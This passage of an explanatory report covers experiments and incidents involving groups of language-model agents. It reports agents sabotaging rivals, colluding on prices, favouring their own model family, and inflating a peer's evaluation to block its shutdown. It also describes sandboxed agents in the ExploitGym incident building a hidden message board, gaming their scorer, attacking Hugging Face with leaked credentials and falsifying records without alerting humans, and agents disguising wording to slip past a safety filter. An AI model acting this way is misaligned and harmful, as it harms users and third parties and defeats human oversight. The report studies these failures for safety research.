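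- If the second agent always copies the first, either choice predicts the outcome. The information is redundant.
- If the gate opens only when the choices differ, one choice by itself reveals nothing, but the two together settle the matter. The information is synergistic.

One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses predict it:

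S = I(V now; V next) − the sum of I(Xₖ now; V next) over all agents

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. V is the group's error, and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. Suppose the group's error carries 0.9 bits of information about its next value. If Xₖ carries 0.05 bits about that value for each of ten agents, S is 0.4, which indicates synergy. If it carries 0.2 bits for each agent, S is −1.1, because the test counts the agents' shared information ten times. A group with some synergy can therefore fail this test.

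Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts: a plain one, one that gave every agent a personality, and one that also told agents to consider what the others might do. Pooled results showed synergy with all three prompts, but the evidence from individual groups was weak, since only about 3.5% had a p-value below 0.05. Telling agents to consider the others made the groups' behaviour more stable and their members' roles more distinct, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

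Synergy and redundancy together predicted success, but neither did alone. This fits the idea that agents need a common aim and different roles. Riedl's results come from one task and don't show that groups do better than a single agent. Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless deliberation when thinking about others.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared four older models with people on the same game. If the total was 100 too high, human groups lowered it by about 77 on average, while model groups overshot, lowering it by about 139. In groups of 10 to 17, 19% of people kept the same guess throughout a game with numerical feedback, which gave the others something stable to adjust to. None of the model agents did this.

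Learning the size of the error also cut the number of rounds that people in groups of two or three needed from 9.3 to 4.3. Models benefited little or did worse, and the extra information didn't help agents that overreacted to it. Some small groups of models did beat people when the feedback was only "too high" or "too low".

### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, directly compared different kinds of awareness. A robot and a simulated human did household jobs, such as moving plates to the kitchen, and could not message each other. The researchers tested every combination of three additions with four models on 1,000 tasks.

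| Addition | Effect |
|---|---|
| When in the same room, each agent sees what the other is doing | Less wasted effort with every model |
| When in the same room, they pool what they know about objects | Up to 25% fewer steps, with little change in success |
| Each predicts the other's next action before choosing its own | Lower success in 15 of 16 comparisons |

With the weakest model, pooling knowledge without seeing the partner gave the worst results of all. An agent's record of an object could change without showing that its partner had moved the object. Adding the source of each update might help, but the experiment didn't test this.

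Prediction may have done harm partly because the predictions were poor. Even with complete information about the objects, the Llama models mispredicted the type of the partner's next action more than half the time. The prompts that asked for predictions also contained more text about the partner's abilities, so prediction itself may not explain the whole effect.

The best-supported kind of awareness is therefore sharing a relevant fact that another agent lacks. It helped most on hidden-profile tasks, though it required a few structured messages and gave up some confidentiality. Seeing a partner's current activity reduced wasted effort in household work. Messages between coding agents prevented some conflicts but didn't produce more working software. In the bug search, it's unclear how much of the benefit came from communication and how much from the freedom to look anywhere. There is little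 evidence so far that asking agents to model each other improves results. If Alder's dispatcher knows that a lane is blocked and Rowan's doesn't, it would probably do better to report the blockage than to predict Rowan's next move.

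## Experiments on conflict, collusion and mutual care between language-model agents

Agents that build software or pool facts together share an aim, so telling a partner about a problem helps both. Alder's and Rowan's dispatchers sometimes share an aim too, but they also compete for shops, customers and pavement space. Other experiments test what agents do when their instructions conflict, when they could profit at customers' expense, and when another agent needs help.

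### Three agents and one program

In the same August 2026 study that tested joint work, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same Python program and told each to convert it to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long, and modelled the situation on behaviour it had seen in real use.

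An agent in this position finds that something keeps undoing its work. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although each was only following its own instructions. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' processes, and disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended.

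| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

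The 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes some episodes that were not peaceful throughout. In these, an agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic points out that more capable models can also take forceful action faster. If a lockout took down a company's service, the company would care about the outage as well as how the conflict ended.

In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They explained the conflict to each other, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that considering what the others want helps make this possible. If so, modelling other agents can help, although it did little good in the household experiment. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. A more direct test of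 collaborative awareness would be to tell half the groups at the start that two other agents have different instructions for the same program, and then compare how much sabotage occurs.

### Why a truce can fail the users

If three users want the same program in three different languages, at most one of them can get what they asked for. A truce between the agents serves the users well if the agents stop and let people decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losing agents handed the program to the winner and abandoned their users' instructions.

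The result of such a contest depends on who picks the criterion. Suppose the three versions compare as follows (the figures are invented):

| Version | Time to answer a request | Time for staff to learn to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 2 milliseconds | 12 days |
| Go | 3 milliseconds | 5 days |
| TypeScript | 8 milliseconds | 1 day |

Rust is faster, but TypeScript is easier to maintain, which may matter more to a small company. In one of Anthropic's episodes, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

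The contest ended a destructive conflict, and a fast program may have been what everyone needed. But a lawyer needs the client's consent to accept even a sensible settlement. Suppose Alder's and Rowan's dispatchers agree that the faster fleet gets the narrow lane every lunchtime. Rowan's customers would wait longer, and its controller might not learn why until they complained. The firms could let the dispatchers agree to stop obstructing each other for an hour, but require both controllers to approve anything more permanent.

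### Sellers that match each other's prices

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product. They paid identical wholesale prices, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board.

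Sellers with the same costs would also end up at the same price if they competed fiercely, so identical prices don't prove collusion. Better evidence would be how far the prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report, although it describes the price matching as collusion. It also doesn't report whether eight sellers colluded less than three did, as expected from the theory of repeated price competition.

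*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a more informative measure. In its experiment, agents set prices for 300 rounds, seeing up to 100 past rounds and their own notes from the previous round. The experimenters then compare prices in roughly the last 50 rounds with the price that competitors would charge in a single round and the price that a monopolist would charge. If these benchmarks are £3 and £5, agents that settle on £4.50 have covered three quarters of the distance from competition to monopoly.

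Similar agents seem to collude most easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents, which give weight to future profits, kept prices 22% above the competitive level with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with a newer closed-source model. Differences between the agents weakened the effect, although a difference in model size alone did little. Telling two patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, brought their prices to 29% below the competitive level.

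This is encouraging because an instruction is easy to add, and conventional pricing algorithms can't follow one. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to include the instruction. Checking the instructions may not be enough either. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that prices also depend on how each firm deploys its agent and on how its competitors behave. A regulator who approved Alder's dispatcher after reading its instructions could still find high prices once that dispatcher was competing with Rowan's.

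Similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Training also affects how agents behave. In a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena, Claude models formed cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make the models resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore reduce such conduct, but they may need another way to protect agents from exploitation.

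### Measuring how agents treat each other

Agents can also give something up for each other. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have welfare, but they can still observe whether one agent acts as if another's welfare matters. Cassel and colleagues tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings, three of them versions of the co-worker role.

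| Role of the agent tested | Situation | Examples of apparent welfare regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A reviewer insults an agent that works for it | Comforts the agent or reports the reviewer |
| Co-worker (three versions) | Another agent needs computing time or other resources | Gives up some of its own |
| Peer | Another agent is stuck on a difficult proof | Offers comfort or practical help |
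| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that might distress a model | Raises concerns, refuses or adds protections |
| Monitor | One agent is using harsh language towards another | Intervenes |

Averaged over the settings, Opus 4.8 showed apparent welfare regard 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models. The average gives equal weight to nine measures, so a different choice of settings could change the ranking. As with awareness, a profile of each model is more informative than a single score. Grok almost never comforted anyone but was the most willing to give up its place in a queue for computing time. Gemini offered practical help to a struggling peer in 29% of sessions, but as a researcher it showed almost no concern for the models in its experiments.

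The agent's role also made a difference. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the models comforted an agent that worked for them in 43% of cases and a peer in 14%. In one co-worker setting, Cassel and colleagues found that Claude almost always gave up some capacity when they told it that it was responsible for how all the agents shared capacity, but almost never did when they told it that it was responsible for its own service.

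In the researcher role, some models added protections that the user hadn't requested. When the experiment set an impossible task, Claude gave the subject a way to leave 29% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT and 2% for Gemini. Claude also sometimes wrote the subject a message to read afterwards, explaining that the task had been part of an experiment. Models added protections of any kind much less often when the experiment measured cheating (3%) than when the user was just curious to see a model in distress (43%). Cassel and colleagues saw no model secretly sabotage the research.

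### Kinder to its own family

Claude showed apparent regard for the welfare of other Claude models 48% of the time, and for that of models from other developers 36% of the time. Gemini also favoured models from its own family, but Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other developers.

Cassel and colleagues swapped the labels in one of the co-worker settings to find out whether Claude was responding to the other agent's behaviour or just to its name. Claude shared resources 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with another copy of Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Across the combinations they tested, only the label had a clear effect, not the actual model.

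Claude's explanations rarely gave the other agent's identity as a reason. In 76% of sessions with a peer labelled as Claude, it justified sharing as the efficient choice. In 87% of sessions with other labels, it justified keeping the resources by saying it needed to focus on its own task. Cassel and colleagues examined transcripts from all seven settings in which the other agent was a Claude model. In about 10% of them, Claude acknowledged that the other agent's identity had influenced its decision, and in 71% it never mentioned that identity. The researchers had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the full version might have mentioned it more often.

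This bias could affect people. Suppose a shop uses an agent running on Claude to assign collection times, and Alder's dispatcher introduces itself as Claude while Rowan's introduces itself as GPT. Rowan's customers might get their shopping later for no good reason, and the shop's records would list efficiency as the reason for the delay. Rowan could also tell its dispatcher to pose as Claude. The shop could avoid both problems by hiding from its agent which model each dispatcher runs on.

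### Why kindness doesn't reveal a motive

Some of Claude's behaviour is what one would expect from genuine concern. It helped a peer much more often when the peer expressed severe distress. As a monitor, it always intervened in a hostile conversation when doing so would leave fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and less often as that number rose.

In the researcher role, Claude also expressed more concern for larger models. Across 66 models, the rank correlation between size and concern was 0.86, and capability added no predictive power. This might be reasonable if larger models are more likely to have welfare, but Claude could also have learned the habit from discussions of the subject.

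Cassel and colleagues call what they measured *apparent* welfare regard. An agent that comforts another may be copying human manners, avoiding anything that resembles distress, or applying its general helpfulness to whoever is present. It may give resources away because it assumes the other agent shares its goal. Labels and job descriptions strongly influenced the agents' behavior, which makes a stable concern for others less likely. Even a sincere attempt to help might not benefit the other agent, because the researchers had to assume that what is good for people is also good for models.

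Agents can also display need strategically. In one co-worker session, a Gemini agent that wanted computing time sent a Kimi agent a fake system message to get it to cancel its own jobs. Agents that received such messages generally recognised that the other agent had sent them. But an agent that only pretends to be struggling could exploit one that responds readily to distress.

### Whether considerate agents are safer

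Caring about each other's welfare could make agents safer by preventing conflicts. They might, for example, share a queue instead of fighting over it. In the conflict over the Python program, an agent with some concern for the others might have asked what they were trying to do before disabling their accounts.

Mutual care could lead agents to shield one another from correction. Cassel and colleagues cite an experiment by Yujin Potter and others in which all eight tested models acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation. The experiment does not show that they did so out of concern for the other model's welfare.

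Researchers could test for a link between welfare regard and collusion by giving the same models chances to help a struggling agent and to report an agent that had broken a rule. If the models that help most also conceal the most, developers would have to choose between consideration and reliable monitoring. If not, they could encourage consideration without making monitoring less reliable. In the meantime, models' bias towards their own family is another reason to use a different family for monitoring, as Anderson recommends.

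### Organisations that behave worse than a single agent

A group of agents can behave badly even if its members feel no loyalty to each other. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a single agent with a team running on the same model. In ten consultancy tasks, a client wanted advice on a goal such as raising a bank's profits or downsizing a company. The researchers based these tasks on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In two software tasks, the agents built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

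With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, "ethics" meant how well a proposal followed principles that Anthropic had published for its models. Another language model graded the proposals, but people who rated 74 of them also scored teams lower, with an average of 0.38 out of 1 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only part of the gap. On the original scale from 1 to 7, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them.

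Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the transcripts, one of which was the division of labour. Suppose that 25 of 100 patients have sepsis, that treating a patient costs 8 units, and that discharging one costs 1. Treating only the 20 clearest cases instead of everyone reduces the average cost per patient from 8 units to (20 × 8 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 2.4, but leaves at least five people with sepsis untreated. An agent whose instructions mention only the average cost would report a large improvement.

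The other cause was that objections had no effect. In the consultancy teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one of the software teams, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had developed a more balanced method itself. Adding reviewers alone didn't close the gap. If Alder divides its dispatcher's job among several agents, an agent that objects to sharing a customer's address should be able to stop the message or reach a controller, because the other agents may ignore its advice.

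The results changed considerably when Shen and colleagues used the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how much teams differed from single agents on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

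On the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap and the teams' business advantage both nearly disappeared, so much of that advantage may have come from doing things a single agent would have avoided. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap between the single agent and the teams remained.

Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the teamwork instructions. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how teams behave on ordinary work, but they are enough to show that a firm can't assume a team will behave as well as the same model working alone.

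### How bad conduct spreads

Another concern is that one misbehaving agent could influence the rest. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, they gave one of six coding agents a belief to spread. Some beliefs were mostly harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the view that AI should dominate people. In another experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files.

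Both kinds of belief could spread, but harmful ones generally spread less well. The model made a large difference. The belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Newer and more capable models tended to resist better. Messages often weakened or changed meaning as agents rephrased them.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, and some warned agents even persuaded the other agent to abandon the idea. Having a task also helped, mainly because busy agents forgot to pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

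The protection a network needs depends on how many others each agent meets. If an agent passes an idea on with probability *p* at each meeting, the idea tends to spread when each agent that holds it meets more than 1/*p* others. When *p* is 50%, the threshold is two meetings. A warning that reduces *p* to 1% raises the threshold to 100, which would protect two dispatchers but perhaps not a marketplace where each agent meets thousands of others.

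Anderson suspects that the risk looks easy to mitigate partly because ideas that would spread in real groups are hard to simulate. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a language model to write and refine the ideas they simulated, and acknowledge that other methods might produce more persuasive ones.

Harmful goals can also persist without conversation. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a harmful goal could pass it to a later agent through saved notes. The later agent carried out the goal in 71% of runs without a defence, 34% when another model checked the notes, and 11% when the agents had no memory tool and used ordinary files instead. The researchers deliberately gave the first agent its harmful goal or values, so these percentages don't indicate how often this would happen in practice. But they are a reason to doubt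 that one simple defence will be enough.

### What the test setting changes

Some features of these experiments made bad behaviour more likely than it would be in a workplace. The agents in the conflict over the Python program had extensive control over a shared machine, and nobody had told them which instructions took priority. A company could prevent much of the damage by limiting the agents' permissions and putting one person in charge. Papadopoulos and colleagues' paired agents often had no task except the one they found in their files, and they could rewrite their own standing instructions. But they had little time to act on what they learned, which may have limited the harm.

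Agents have also sabotaged each other without anyone planning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a faulty set-up in which many Mythos 5 agents shut down other agents that shared their resources, while trying to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was causing the shutdowns and began to disguise their wording. So the sabotage in the designed experiment isn't just a product of its instructions, although in both cases the agents were competing inside a computer system that Anthropic had set up.

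Most of this evidence also comes from Anthropic's staff or research fellows, and much of it concerns Claude models. The work on welfare regard and the spread of ideas tested models from several developers and found large differences between them. It would be useful to repeat the conflict over the Python program with agents from different developers, especially because Claude favoured its own family in the welfare experiments. Three copies of Mythos 5 may agree on a truce more easily than a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini agent would.

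Agents may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In Cassel and colleagues' study, agents mentioned the possibility of a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Das and colleagues discarded runs in which an agent's private reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, but they acknowledge that this method can also miss unstated suspicions.

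Agents that suspect their situation isn't real may behave better, in which case experiments would understate the danger, but suspicion can also make them more reckless. After investigating several cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. An agent that thinks its rivals and their users are fictional has less reason not to sabotage them.

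Researchers could test whether agents behave differently when the stakes seem real by running the same conflict with stronger and weaker signs that real customers depend on the program. If agents sabotage each other less when the customers seem real, the existing results overstate the danger. If they sabotage each other more, a truce in the laboratory is weak evidence that agents would also reach one in deployment.

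## What large groups of agents have done in practice

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two months earlier, about 1,200 of its agents that were supposed to work alone found each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Nobody set up either case to study collaborative awareness, so neither has a comparison group. But these groups were much larger than those in most of the experiments, and their actions had consequences outside a laboratory.

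### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it.

OpenAI's researchers made the main divisions of labour themselves. They split the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. The researchers also set easier problems, including a related question about fluids without internal friction, which nearly 100 agents solved after about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution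 to build on.

The groups worked separately at first. Researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. One of the researchers, Dan Roberts, described their role as "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The group that found the proof had received insights this way, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

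Keeping the groups apart at first guards against shared errors, as it does for robots that vote. In this case, though, people decided when to share and what was worth sharing.

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were extremely long, nearly all the output was work rather than conversation. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided the work, or whether a smaller group could have done it. One of its researchers put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

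The agents' proof also relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years, according to Quanta Magazine. A third mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, was using OpenAI's models for related work at the time, and appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from his work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before he published it. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from his use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. If that happened, information passed from his project to the agents' through training, and monitoring the agents' messages would not have revealed it.

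### A shared plan for Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer could check. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a human effort to write a checkable proof, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, whereas he was working on a more modern proof.

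According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They also duplicated work. The work went better when the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and records which ones each proof depends on.

Suppose theorem T follows from A and B, and B follows from C. One agent can prove T assuming A and B are true, while a second works on A, a third on B and a fourth on C. The agents need to know only what the statements are and which have been proved, so they don't have to read each other's proofs. In this form of collaborative awareness, each agent shares only the small part of its work that the others depend on.

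If C is false, nobody will ever prove it, and the proof of B is useless. Lean checks proofs but can't detect that an unproved statement is false. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false ones early. Agents also corrected each other's plans. When one agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, another noticed that the proof needed a result expected to take months.

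People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally set priorities, but they contributed no other mathematics. Lean and two independent checking programs verified the result, which used about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The contrast between the failed and successful attempts suggests that the shared plan helped, but Prove2Me also made checking faster and let agents search for existing results, either of which could explain part of the improvement. Mathematics also suits large groups unusually well because a program can reject any wrong step. Alder and Rowan could give their dispatchers a shared list of tasks, but no program could verify that the dispatchers had treated every customer fairly.

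### How isolated agents found each other

The July incident began with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. They ran on an unreleased research model or on GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

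Some tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't allow what they required. Agents that were stuck began to look for ways to cheat. They examined a service that all the sandboxes used to install software, and noticed traces that other agents had left there. On 8 July, one agent used the service to leave a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

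The agents detected each other and then began to share information, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. Something similar happened in the experiment where four agents used a common scratch store and had not been told about each other. In both cases, the agents needed only a place that several of them could write to and a reason to look there.

This had happened before. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent in a training run in May that needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to agents that were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed testing the next day. According to OpenAI,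 the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the communication was.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new board. They made quick progress at first, working out within hours how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers.

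Much of what followed, including the attack, was therefore based on a mistake. Sharing didn't correct it, because the agents had all drawn the same conclusion from the same paper. They also had little chance to learn otherwise, since an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and couldn't report that cheating had worked.

### Who assigned the work

The agent that started the board was running out of budget, the amount of work it could do before it had to stop. About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent sent it a file of findings, and the second agent took over. Wijk and colleagues call the second agent PHASEONE[big], with part of its name redacted.

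PHASEONE[big] was concerned about duplicated effort and assigned work to hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. It was influential, but other agents coordinated most of the later attack.

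The agents also developed conventions for avoiding conflicts. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or announce a plan and invite vetoes. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because the team had agreed that only the owner would do that. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

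In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a higher-stakes proposal. None of them answered, and the agent treated their silence as consent. The silence could have meant that they agreed or that they hadn't seen the message, which is a practical form of the two generals' problem.

Another convention, the use of mailboxes, spread without a plan. One agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea and posted instructions. Other agents adopted the practice after seeing it work. Towards the end, an agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents started to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had done so by 13 July, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

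### Risking a task for the group

In some of the agents' experiments, an agent might have to try a technique on its own task to learn whether it worked, with a good chance of failing the task or crashing. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

The recruiters could be insistent. One reminded a reluctant agent that it had already seen its answer by cheating. The agents believed this meant it could no longer pass, while the information it could provide would save hundreds of others. The agent hesitated over the budget it would lose but apparently went ahead. Another volunteer tried to trigger a restart of its environment and never reported back. The others concluded it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

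The agent that had first suggested collecting information about the scorer in this way prepared to do so itself, but called it off minutes before submitting, after estimating the risk to its own task.

A simple calculation helps to judge how much selflessness these decisions required. Suppose an agent has a chance *q* of passing its own task and loses it by volunteering. Its experiment would raise the chances of *n* other agents by *r* each. If it values another agent's success *w* times as much as its own, volunteering is worthwhile when:

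*w* × *n* × *r* > *q*

If there are 300 other agents and each gains 0.1 percentage points, *n* × *r* is 0.3. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would then volunteer only if *w* were above 2, meaning that it cared more about a stranger's success than its own. An agent that gives itself a 2% chance would volunteer if *w* were above 0.07. Many of the volunteers believed they couldn't pass anyway, so their sacrifices are evidence of some regard for the group, but not necessarily much. One agent provided stronger evidence by agreeing to end its run with a very large budget left, though even it reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

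### Why agents joined the attack

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find records there of other attempts at their tasks, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. The share of active agents that took part rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

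Wijk and colleagues had AI tools analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
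| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program that they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Helping others was the least common motive for the attack, but the group still supplied the credentials, the methods and the idea that Hugging Face was worth attacking. In some cases it also supplied a justification. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

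Agents often recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part after it concluded that the activity was malicious. The group could also restrain its members. An agent that wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it saw it as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Deferring to the group had a good result this time, but the agent didn't ask a human.

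None of the agents tried to alert a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and some reported problems on the message board instead. Agents that share information freely with each other may therefore tell their overseers nothing.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't link its own agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

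### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had a record of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. That was too much to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise it.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the incident, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry this made their account too charitable or exaggerated how well the agents had coordinated. They saw no sign that the model lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been better for at least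 some of the checks.

The conclusions Wijk and colleagues could draw also depended on their access to transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity on their second visit but over 90% on their third. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, and learned only on the last visit that it was usually the name of an agent. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. The cases found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

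OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions in advance, and could redact confidential information. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. Their scope excluded how its training had produced the behaviour, so the main evidence on that comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company's report for treating the problem as mostly routine and for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning.

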